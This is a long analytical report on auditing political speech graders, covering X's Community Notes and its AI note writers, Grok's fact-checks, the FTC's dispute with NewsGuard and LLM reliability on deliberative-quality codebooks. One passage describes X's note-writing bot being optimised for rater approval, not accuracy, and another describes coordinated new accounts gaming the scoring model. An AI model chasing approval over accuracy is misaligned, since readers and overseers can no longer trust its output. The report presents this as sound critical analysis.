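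X's guide discloses this rule and says that the company plans to change it. The audit found that contributors had written 2,981 notes defending the posts in the study, and that 60.6% of the ratings on those notes were favourable, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading. Under the rule, a note can't clear a politician whose true statement comes under suspicion, even if both parties' supporters would approve the note.

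Goyal and colleagues used the open data to propose a fix to how notes are scored. After accounting for viewpoint, the current model gives all raters equal influence on a note's score, even those who rate carelessly or to help their side. Their version gives more weight to raters whose past ratings track note quality, which the model estimates from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 presidential election, it matched the existing model's accuracy on widely seen notes with 26–40% fewer ratings.

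X sometimes acts on outside criticism. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, complaints about slow notes led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. Researchers have also used the data to show that contributors flag Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. None of these people needed X's permission to examine the data, and X didn't choose or pay them. The two firms that X hired under the Digital Services Act had a legal right to far more information, but the second firm reached no conclusion on the central questions.

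### When AI began writing the notes

In September 2025 X let outside developers run bots that write notes. A new bot has to submit 50 test notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinion. It then gets a daily quota that rises with its success. Human volunteers still rate the notes, and the same algorithm decides which ones X shows.

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, uses the public data to evaluate the first seven months. It counted 31,464 notes from 24 active AI accounts, or 7.4% of all notes.

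| Outcome by March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful and shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |

Among notes that got a decision, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. The gap was also large on politics, where X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post didn't need a note. For example, bots corrected jokes, and one gave the precise source of a clip that was obviously entertainment.

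These figures don't prove that the bots were better fact-checkers, because bots and people choose different posts, and a bot can skip any post on which agreement looks unlikely. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is a fairer test because it ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. According to Miller and colleagues, the AI was slower than the human writers, but raters liked its notes more than the average human note after accounting for how many people saw them.

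The raters do catch some bad mistakes. CJR, an American journalism magazine, found two AI notes that raters kept off the site. One placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended", and the other called the sitting president a private citizen.

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, used the open data to show that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. It thought hobbyists and researchers ran the accounts. R Street admitted that the data didn't identify the operators, but described the most productive ones as small-scale developers and argued on that basis against state laws that would burden them.

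In the autumn, X's engineers disclosed that they ran the most prolific AI writer of Community Notes. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that this writer's six accounts produced more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all notes that raters found helpful. X now drafts most of the notes its users see, although it set up Community Notes partly so that the company would no longer decide what was misinformation.

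Miller and colleagues reply that X's bot uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as any other bot, and that people still decide which notes X shows. X therefore can't push a one-sided note through merely by writing it. But its bot also chooses which posts get a draft. If it checked one party's politicians quickly and the other's slowly, the overall effect would be unfair even if every note were accurate. X also has advantages of scale. DiResta notes that X generated about 240,000 drafts in June, of which about 3,600 became helpful notes, and that an outsider would have to pay for access to Grok and X's posts. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the notes from X's accounts succeed, which is no better than the rate for other leading bots.

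The episode counts against the view that open data is enough, because capable people analysed every note and rating for months without learning the most important fact about who wrote the notes. X has since released the writer's code, its prompts and a list of its accounts, so anyone can now study which politicians it checks. An operator that wants credit for openness should have to name who runs each part of its system from the start.

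### Why Grok is harder to check

Grok answers almost everyone who asks. *Fact-check?* follows 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. The median reply took 59 seconds. X eventually showed a note on only 3.3% of the posts in the final sample, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. For posts about politics and government, the share was 2.7%.

Grok also clears people by calling their posts true, which Community Notes can't do. Of the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Grok may help a politician falsely accused of lying more than Community Notes would, at least if Grok is right.

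It is much harder for the public to check whether Grok is right. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. As a check, the study put 600 of the requests to a second AI system, Perplexity. When Perplexity could give a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This suggests Grok wasn't answering at random, but two systems that read the same websites can make the same mistake.

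A politician who objects to a Community Note on X can look up how people rated it and recalculate its score. If she objects to a verdict from Grok, she can only read the answer and ask again. X could narrow this gap by publishing with each verdict a log of the model version, the searches and the pages Grok read. Her staff could then see whether Grok had misread a good source or relied on a bad one, errors that call for different complaints.

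### Too few people to do the checking

Public audits need people to take part. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings, and that this share has been fairly stable for three years. The number of people who write notes has mostly been falling. Indicator reports that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024.

R Street thinks better use of raters' time would help. It estimates that 7,040 AI notes simply lacked attention, and that rating them all would produce about 6,193 more helpful notes. That is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the notes people ignored are as good as the ones they chose to rate. R Street also suggests adding AI raters, whose votes would count less than human votes. Bots already write most of the successful notes, so this would leave the public with only a small role in the process.

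Supporters of this view can reply that politicians graded by any speech-grading system have a stronger motive to check it than volunteers do. Suppose a member of Congress makes 5,000 statements and a dashboard flags 50 as personal attacks. An assistant can read all 50 in an afternoon. Showing that the dashboard missed a rival's attacks is much harder. If it missed 25 among the rival's 4,950 unflagged statements, the assistant would have to read about 200 statements, on average, to find each one. Open data is therefore better at exposing false accusations than undeserved leniency, and it helps a party leader with a research staff more than an independent with none.

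### When the two sides won't agree

More raters wouldn't settle every undecided note. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings to qualify for display, but raters with different viewpoints hadn't agreed on them.

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a bot she built before the November elections. It watched for requests about American elections, looked for evidence and drafted notes, which she approved before submission. Evidence was unexpectedly hard to find. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answered rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot couldn't read their posts without paying. It frequently had to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already said.

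Accurate notes could still fail. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer presented routine updates to the Associated Press vote count as proof of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and bots wrote notes, but none passed.

One defence of the rule is that a missing note does less damage than a partisan one. That is reasonable for a politician whose post is under review, because she keeps her reputation unless some of her own side's supporters agree that she misled people. It is much less comforting to the election officials in Los Angeles, whom the rumour accused of fraud. DiResta, who supports the program, thinks a correction from the crowd can persuade people who distrust institutions, but this can only happen if the crowd produces one.

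The rule would also work poorly for a civility ranking, which has to place every politician, whereas Community Notes can leave a post without a note. An operator could require agreement across parties before labelling a statement as an attack, and leave disputed statements out of the score. That would make the labels easier to defend, but it would also exclude many of the accusations that voters most want judged.

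### Gaming an open system

Anyone who knows how a system works can try to exploit it. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research that found that careless and strategic raters distort the scores of notes. The scoring model treats a new rater as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate a viewpoint, and it attributes a neutral rater's approval to a note's quality rather than its slant. A group of new accounts can therefore look like the impartial raters the system is designed to find.

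X's own note writer is a lawful example of the same thing. Its engineers trained one of X's Grok models on what raters had found helpful in the past, added other models that reject drafts likely to fail, and set the writer to delete notes that get poor early ratings. All of this is public and probably makes the notes clearer. But a writer optimised for approval will learn whatever pleases raters, who don't reward accuracy alone.

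Politicians would adapt as well. A speechwriter who knows the DQI's generous rule on respect can add one courteous sentence to a hostile speech.

Fixing the rule that rewards the courteous sentence is better than keeping the codebook secret. Large parties could work out much of a hidden codebook by comparing speeches with scores, but small ones couldn't. Operators can also temporarily withhold some details, such as which speeches they will use to test the system. Goyal and colleagues show that the model itself can become harder to game. In simulated attacks on real notes, the attacks changed the targeted scores much less under their weighting than under the current method.

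### Rerunning a system that keeps changing

Even complete disclosure may not let an outsider reproduce a score. A commercial model can change or disappear, as Jacob and colleagues concede about theirs. X's note writer searches the web as it works, so someone who reran it today with the same prompt and version of Grok would find different pages and might get a different note as a result.

Critics can still check the labels without an exact rerun if the operator has archived all of them. They can take 300 statements that the system labelled as attacks, hide the speakers' names, and ask readers from both parties whether they agree. An operator that wants to allow exact reruns can use a model that anyone may download and keep, and save a copy of each web page the model reads. That model might be somewhat weaker, but the trade-off is usually worthwhile for labelling insults in old speeches.

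The operator's control over the rules is a more serious problem. X decided that notes defending a post would stay hidden, sets the quotas for bots, and can rewrite the scoring formula whenever it likes. Because the code is public, critics can compare versions and see what changed, but they can't stop the change. A politician who proves that a score is wrong can't make the operator correct it. X could also stop releasing the data, perhaps just after someone had found something embarrassing in it, so somebody would have to make publication compulsory. A regulator could do that without judging whether any particular speech was civil.

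## The view that there should be no official auditor

Some people would deny the state even the power to make operators publish their data. To them, a score for a politician's honesty is an opinion about a public figure, much like a newspaper's endorsement, and a government that checks such opinions is checking its critics. They object to giving anyone the official job of deciding which graders are sound, but they accept unofficial audits. In their view, anyone may commission an audit, run one from public data or ignore the score.

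In the United States, supporters of this view can appeal to the First Amendment, which restrains the government and protects private speakers, including biased and careless ones. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about state laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not decide the right balance of private expression. An official who found a civility ranking unfair to one party and ordered a correction would be doing something very similar. European law also protects opinions, but it leaves governments more room to regulate them.

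Supporters expect competition among graders to make an official auditor unnecessary. A grader that misjudges politicians should lose readers to a more accurate one, and politicians can speed this up because they have press offices and access to reporters. Language models also make it cheaper to enter the market. A party that dislikes the Polarization Research Lab's definition of a personal attack could write its own codebook, apply it to the same speeches and publish a rival ranking.

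The best test of this view is a dispute between the US government and NewsGuard, an organisation that rates the reliability or conduct of news outlets. Although NewsGuard grades outlets rather than politicians, and its staff do the grading, the dispute shows what can happen when officials think a private rater is biased against their side.

### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

Two veteran journalists, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded NewsGuard in 2018. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company has rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites. Its analysts judge each outlet on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes provably false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, for a maximum of 100. The outlet can comment on the findings before publication,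 and senior staff check every score. NewsGuard then publishes the score with a "Nutrition Label" that gives its evidence and any relevant comments from the outlet.

NewsGuard's ratings depend on the choice of weights as much as a civility ranking does. NewsGuard has long given 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Four disclosure criteria, such as naming authors and labelling advertisements, are worth 25 points together. An outlet that failed only those four would score 75, while one that failed only the two heaviest criteria would score 60. Most journalists would probably accept that order, but someone who thinks hidden ownership is the worst fault could defend a different one.

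Subscribers see the scores beside links in their search results. Advertisers use them because the average automated ad campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than a brand could vet itself. NewsGuard reported that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site the Kremlin controls.

Outlets with low scores often call NewsGuard biased. The left-leaning Consortium News sued it for defamation and lost because a federal court held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. The conservative network Newsmax urged Republican lawmakers and officials to act against the company. NewsGuard replies that it scores Fox News above MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) argues that NewsGuard should not need this defence, since its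 whole business is expressing opinions.

### The demand for NewsGuard's records

The Federal Trade Commission enforces American competition and consumer law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then one of its commissioners, wrote on X that no government agency should be policing speech. He also accused NewsGuard of leading possibly illegal advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made him chairman two months later.

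On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests for material going back to January 2018, covering NewsGuard's rating methods, customers, communications and finances. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages and met FTC staff at least ten times. In January 2026 the staff accepted that it had satisfied all but five of the requests, and narrowed four of those five. The next day NewsGuard petitioned the FTC to cancel the whole demand.

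Ferguson denied the petition that March in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He explained that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable outlets when placing ads. An agreement among competitors to boycott the same outlets can break antitrust law regardless of the opinions behind their list, and a rater's files might show how the agencies used the list.

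NewsGuard called the demand retaliation for its ratings. Ferguson answered that the FTC had 17 such demands outstanding, including some to advertising agencies and trade associations that had not engaged in the same speech. He added that NewsGuard would face no penalty for refusing unless a court ordered it to comply. He also said the company had not claimed to have changed anything it published.

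The demands to advertising agencies are his best evidence, since a grudge against NewsGuard would not explain them. They don't settle the matter, because other raters and advocacy groups also received demands, and an official who disliked the whole field could have targeted all of it. Ferguson's role also weakens the FTC's case, because he wrote the order rejecting the charge of retaliation and his own remarks were NewsGuard's main evidence for it.

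Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reports that NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, had already told a court that the demand had led the company to stop publishing some reports on domestic misinformation. He put the cost of compliance at more than 30% of NewsGuard's total revenue. The petition to the FTC had given a smaller figure, just over 28% of its revenue from services to advertisers. Ferguson considered this a normal cost of being investigated, but a small university laboratory with a similar bill might take its scores down.

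### The merger condition

The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic (IPG). As a condition, it barred the merged company, the largest advertising group in the world, from making agreements that steered advertising according to an outlet's political or ideological viewpoints.

Newsmax and others told the FTC that this wording might not be strong enough. In September the FTC extended the definition to cover opinions about whether an outlet's reporting is true and whether it follows journalistic standards. The order doesn't name NewsGuard, but the extended definition closely describes the company's product.

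Ferguson defends the condition as a remedy for collusion, which is easier when fewer agencies control the market. He notes that it covers every rating service, and that it cannot have caused the demand because the FTC sent the demand first. But NewsGuard cites the condition as evidence of the FTC's motive, not as a cause of the demand.

The condition also seems to go further than the stated problem, collusion, requires. A ban on agreements between competing agencies would have dealt with that, but the condition also stops Omnicom from deciding on its own to make NewsGuard's ratings a standard part of its service.

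### The lawsuit and the settlement

NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, asking a federal court in Washington to block the demand and the merger condition. It relied partly on NRA v. Vullo, in which the Supreme Court unanimously held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, represents NewsGuard.

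In April the FTC and eight states settled with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC said the agencies had worked through trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", under which websites said to contain misinformation risked losing all advertising from the agencies' clients. Its complaint alleged that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British rater, had used the misinformation label to cut off money from disfavoured political views. A judge approved the settlement, and no trial tested these allegations.

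The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard the next day. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC told the court the settlement had resolved the issues behind the demand. The three agencies had accepted terms that the FTC called materially identical to Omnicom's. They could no longer use judgements of accuracy or journalistic standards to direct clients' money unless a client explicitly asked. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made its position worse, because the restriction now covered more of its potential customers.

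Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. She found that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not fix, but she left it free to ask again. Her decision did not settle whether the FTC had retaliated.

NewsGuard appealed. Before the appeals court heard the case, a sixth agency, Havas, accepted similar terms, so all the agencies the FTC calls the "Big Six" are now under such orders.

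The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard arguments on 6 October 2026. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that Corn-Revere told the judges that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private speakers. The judges asked him what harm the FTC had done to NewsGuard, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. NewsGuard no longer has to hand over its files, but the restrictions on its customers remain.

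### The Media Matters case

Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, had more success against the same agency. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies paused their advertising, and X's owner, Elon Musk, sued Media Matters. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the group's records as part of its boycott investigation.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". She found that Media Matters could probably show that the FTC would not have sent the demand if it had not wanted to retaliate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her order while the FTC appealed. Judge Justin Walker dissented. He saw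 Ferguson's remarks as a campaign against censorship, and said that the public expects officials to announce their enforcement priorities.

The appeal court never ruled on the merits. It heard arguments on 13 April 2026, but the FTC withdrew the demand that week, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Under the settlement, the FTC confirmed that Media Matters was not a target of any investigation and promised never to send it a similar demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory". The result was good for Media Matters, but other raters did not get the appeal court precedent they might have hoped for.

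Media Matters could point to a particular article that had angered powerful people, but NewsGuard publishes thousands of ratings. Ferguson argued that NewsGuard could not show retaliation without identifying the speech that prompted the demand. The operator of a speech-grading system that labels millions of statements would have the same difficulty.

### Whether having no auditor protects the graders

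The NewsGuard dispute is good evidence that official access to a rater's files is dangerous. The FTC asked how NewsGuard had developed its method and how each rating had changed over time. An honest auditor would ask for the same information. If Congress created an auditor of political graders, a hostile appointee could make these requests without having to allege collusion.

The United States has no official auditor of news ratings, but the FTC still put pressure on NewsGuard through its general powers over competition and mergers. It would have those powers with or without an auditor, so refusing to create one takes away only one means of government pressure.

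A narrow law might protect graders better than no law. The EU, for example, bans interference with the content of credit ratings. A similar American rule could stop government agencies from using merger conditions to penalise ratings they dislike, while still letting them prosecute real collusion. People who want no official auditor could reasonably support that rule if it didn't also create an office to inspect the graders.

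### Whether users can tell good ratings from bad

Competition corrects a rater only if its users notice its mistakes. Readers can check a restaurant critic's judgment by eating at the restaurant. People who use a news rating to decide which sites to avoid rarely read the sites they avoid, so they may never learn that a rating was wrong. Economists use the term credence goods for products like this, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them.

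Advertisers also have little reason to care if a rater scores some websites too low. If a rater wrongly gives low scores to 100 of the 44,000 websites in a campaign, the advertiser loses about 0.2% of the places where its advertisements could run, and would probably never notice. Each of those websites loses a customer. But if the rater misses a Russian propaganda site, the advertiser may get bad press. Competition for advertisers therefore pushes raters to be too harsh rather than too lenient.

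Voters have different incentives. Someone who supports a senator may prefer the dashboard that ranks her first, whatever its error rate. With rival graders, each party would then have a score to quote, and the less accurate graders could still do well. The criticism of NewsGuard shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge ratings. Within a few months, one advocacy group reported that NewsGuard's ratings were biased against conservatives, and another reported that they favoured conservatives.

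Supporters can answer that published evidence makes a grader easier to check. A reader who doubts NewsGuard's view of an outlet can read the Nutrition Label and check its examples. Someone who has the list of statements that a dashboard counted as attacks can check them in much the same way. This is a fair answer for graders that publish their evidence, but the view gives nobody the power to make the others publish theirs.

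Competition also needs customers who are free to choose. The FTC says it wants agencies to compete over safety standards instead of sharing one, and if they colluded, they were preventing the competition on which this view depends. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for such tools, which makes it unlikely to have led any collusion. The FTC's remedy also hinders competition, because better ratings can't easily win customers if the six largest agencies can't offer any rater's judgement of journalistic standards unless a client asks for it. Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026) reports that the investigation also reached Ad Fontes Media, a rival to NewsGuard.

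### Graders that governments run or fund

The free-speech argument protects private operators from the government, so it doesn't cover a government ministry that grades opposition politicians. American law lets the government express its own opinions, but it doesn't give an agency a constitutional right to hide its methods from Congress or the public. People who oppose official auditors because they think the state should not judge political speech should want the ministry's system shut down, or at least audited.

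Public funding is a harder problem. Ferguson claimed in his November 2024 post that the Global Engagement Center, a State Department body set up to counter foreign propaganda, had funded NewsGuard. NewsGuard has said its federal work is about hostile foreign governments, which is different from rating American outlets. Even so, a politician with a poor score has good reason to ask whether the government helped pay for it.

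American courts do not usually treat a private body as part of the state just because the state pays it. In Rendell-Baker v. Kohn (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it dismissed teachers, although the public supplied nearly all its money. A president could therefore give grants to a friendly group that ranks senators for honesty, and the group would probably keep its right to free speech. The senators would struggle to bring a constitutional claim unless they could show that officials influenced the scores.

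People who want no official auditor need an exception for such cases. A legislature could require an outside audit of any system for grading politicians that a government runs or funds. The auditor should not answer to the ministry that funds the system. Britain's National Audit Office is a useful precedent, since it reports on public spending to a parliamentary committee with an opposition chair. A similar office could establish who chose the codebook and whether ministers saw the scores early. Private graders that took no public money would be outside its remit.

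### Whether a machine's score is its operator's speech

NewsGuard's staff write and review its ratings, so it has a strong claim that the ratings are its own speech. The law is less settled for labels that a language model assigns to 2.2 million statements. If those labels are not anybody's speech, the government may have much more freedom to regulate them.

Early cases favoured operators. In Search King v. Google (2003), a company sued Google for lowering its PageRank, the score Google's software gave to web pages. A federal court in Oklahoma held that the score was a protected opinion about the page's importance, even though a formula had produced it. In 2014 a New York court similarly protected the Chinese search engine Baidu when activists sued it for leaving out pages about democracy in China.

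Scholars disagreed about how far free-speech protection should extend to the output of software. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk, in a 2012 paper commissioned by Google, argued that search results express the editorial judgements of the engineers who design the software. Tim Wu replied in *Machine Speech* (2013) that the law should distinguish works that communicate ideas from tools that mainly carry out a task. A ranking of politicians would probably pass Wu's test more easily than a map or a search box, because its main purpose is to tell voters who behaves badly.

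Language models weaken the link between the engineer's judgement and the system's output. In a separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform that told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left the model to decide what was hateful. She doubted that a human would then have made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. The Court left that question open. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

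But Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment also protects people's interest in receiving information, so a chatbot's answers could deserve protection even though the chatbot has no rights.

Whether scores count as the operator's speech may therefore depend on how much the operator decides for itself. Jacob and colleagues wrote a detailed definition of a personal attack, tested the model against it and published the results under their own names, so they seem to have a strong claim that the scores are their speech. X seems to have a weaker claim to Grok's verdicts, because a user chooses the post, the model selects the evidence and nobody at X reads the answer before it appears.

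Operators may also be tempted to make conflicting arguments. An operator that takes Forethought's advice and tells a politician who sues that it only reports what its method produces will find it harder to tell a regulator that every score is its own considered opinion. Treating automated output as a platform's own speech can also expose the platform to lawsuits. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeal court treated TikTok's automated recommendations as the company's own speech and therefore held that TikTok lacked the immunity platforms have for what their users post.

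Even if the scores are protected speech, American law allows some disclosure rules. The government can usually require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell, but courts are much less tolerant of laws that make companies explain their opinions. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A rule that made operators name their funders and the model they used would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, at least for operators that sell their scores, but courts would probably block one that made them justify their definition of civility to an official.

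## Whether speech quality can be measured well enough to audit

An auditor checking a score for civility or reasoning needs something to compare it with, and the usual substitute for a direct measurement is agreement among careful graders who work separately. If several of them give a speech the same mark, the mark probably reflects something in the speech, and the auditor can treat a system that departs from it as mistaken. The auditor has no standard to apply when the graders can't agree.

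Recent studies suggest that graders agree fairly well on whether politicians behave themselves and much less well on whether they argue well.

### Six models and 100 committee meetings

The most detailed recent test came from Shizgal and colleagues in October 2026. Six models marked 700 segments from 100 Knesset committee meetings about bills, held between 2018 and 2026. They used six codebooks: the original DQI, four written by a language model, and one the researchers made by merging and correcting two of those four.

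| Codebook | Average alpha | Highest criterion | Lowest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DQI | 0.40 | Respect toward groups, 0.60 | Level of justification, 0.08 |
| From academic literature | 0.49 | Respect and civility, 0.79 | Level of justification, 0.20 |
| From literature and transcripts | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management, 0.69 | Chair's effectiveness, 0.22 |
| From transcripts, English prompt | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.83 | Emotional regulation, 0.15 |
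| From transcripts, Hebrew prompt | 0.58 | Decorum and tone, 0.80 | Chair's efficiency, 0.36 |
| From transcripts, merged by hand | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.80 | Emotional regulation, 0.19 |

Researchers who code texts often treat an alpha of 0.80 as good enough for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. No codebook's average reaches 0.67, but several of the criteria for decorum reach 0.80. Agreement on level of justification, at 0.08, is barely better than chance.

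The codebooks drawn only from transcripts did better partly because they have no criterion for level of justification, the DQI criterion on which the models did worst.

These figures also measure agreement on the average score for a whole meeting. A score for one politician would usually be based on far fewer words, so it would probably be less reliable.

An operator might hope to fix weak agreement by averaging more models. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ graders from the reliability $r$ of a single one:

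$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ is 0.08, averaging six models gives a reliability of about 0.34, and the operator would need about 46 models to reach 0.80. Both figures assume that the models make independent mistakes. Models trained on much of the same text probably share some mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

Five of the six models were small enough for a laboratory to run itself, so larger ones might agree more closely.

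### A model checking the models

To test validity, Shizgal and colleagues compared the scores with labels from another model, GPT-6-luna, on 36,341 three-turn exchanges. They used each meeting's share of good exchanges as a stand-in for its true quality. Ranking the meetings by codebook score gave a broadly similar order, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

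With a correlation of 0.6, the two methods would still often disagree. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the methods would agree on which of two meetings was better about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The stand-in is also weak evidence of quality. Two people labelled 162 exchanges, and the researchers dropped the 14 on which the two disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. On 50 of the remaining exchanges, GPT-6-luna matched the human label 82% of the time, but 36 of the 50 were poor, so always answering "poor" would have scored 72%. GPT-6-luna does have some skill, since it scored 77% on a measure that gives good and poor exchanges equal weight, compared with about 42% for always answering "poor". But with only 50 exchanges, its true rate of agreement with the human labels could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%.

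The judge's instructions also favor good manners. It had to mark an exchange as poor if two of the three turns were fragments, even if the third contained a reasoned point. A mocking question could earn an exchange a poor mark even if the other person answered seriously. Every codebook rewards respect too, so a rowdy meeting would score badly on both measures whether or not anyone argued well. This may explain why the DQI codebook reached a correlation of 0.59 even though the models barely agreed about justification. Shizgal and colleagues accept that a correlation doesn't establish accuracy and that future work would benefit from human marks.

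Oswald's dissertation on online discussion gives another reason to suspect that such scores reward form. Oswald found that an automatic toxicity detector combined with comment length corresponded to established indicators of deliberative quality on Reddit.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five language models. The groups did about as well as people on respect, justification and engagement. They made only small gains on a separate test of whether members came to share policy preferences to the same extent that they shared views about the issue. Flechtner concludes that the DQI measures how participants talk but not whether they reason together. Although these participants were language models, politicians could also follow good form without much thought.

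*Textual Indicators of Deliberative Dialogue*, a 2023 review of 67 studies, found that measures of online discussion generally had little validation against an outside standard.

### Why other studies report better results

Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same index, finding that models from OpenAI and Google applied the DQI about as reliably as human coders. The models in the Knesset study had only the codebook, but Bosley's had the advantage of prompts that could include up to 50 speeches that people had already scored. Most of the improvement from adding examples came from the first 25 to 50.

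Bosley (2024), an earlier draft with the same title, also used different texts, about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress, each by one person. Its best model gave the same mark as the experts 68% of the time. Level of justification was a problem there too, because extra examples made most models' errors on it larger.

The draft's test of human-level performance was too easy because it treated an average error of one point as the work of a good human coder. If marks ran from 0 to 3 and speeches were spread evenly across them, a grader who gave every speech a 1 without reading it would be off by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of one. The published version relies on standard reliability measures, which are much harder to satisfy by giving every speech the same mark.

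Liu's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), seems to contradict the Knesset result even more directly. Two trained people and four models marked 200 short contributions to House of Commons debates. On level of justification, agreement was 0.78 between the two people and 0.74 between the models and the lead coder, Liu. But Liu's main statistic was Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from Krippendorff's alpha.

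The choice of agreement measure can matter a great deal. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 speeches and agree on 90 of them. They could each have passed 50 speeches, or they could each have passed 95 and never failed the same one.

| | Each passes 50 | Each passes 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches on which they agree | 90 | 90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

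Two graders who pass nearly every speech will agree most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a large correction for this, and Gwet's AC1 makes a much smaller one. Both statistics have defenders, but an auditor who wants to know whether graders can pick out the bad speeches should look at alpha. An auditing standard should name the statistic in advance, because an operator that chooses its own can pick the one that makes its system look better.

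A lack of variety among the segments may also have lowered the models' agreement about justification in the Knesset. In a long segment with many speakers, someone will usually have given the two complete arguments that earn the DQI's top mark. If most segments deserved the same mark, there were few real differences between them for the models to detect.

People have done better with single speeches. When Steenbergen and colleagues tested the DQI, two of its four inventors separately marked the 56 Commons speeches. Their score for level of justification was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders and corrects for chance much as alpha does. Their overall agreement was 91.5%, but this was somewhat inflated because three of the nine judgements per speech came out the same every time. Without those three, it was 87%.

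### When people don't agree either

*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 50 automated measures with human marks on 3,862 comments about news videos. Newer methods generally matched the human marks better than word lists did, but how much better depended on the quality being measured. The study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, reports how well human coders agreed with each other and gives F1 scores for five combinations of model and prompt. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the comments that have a quality and flags few that don't.

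| Quality | Human coders' alpha | Models' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.67 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Interactivity | 0.56 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Rationality | 0.23 | 0.24–0.47 |

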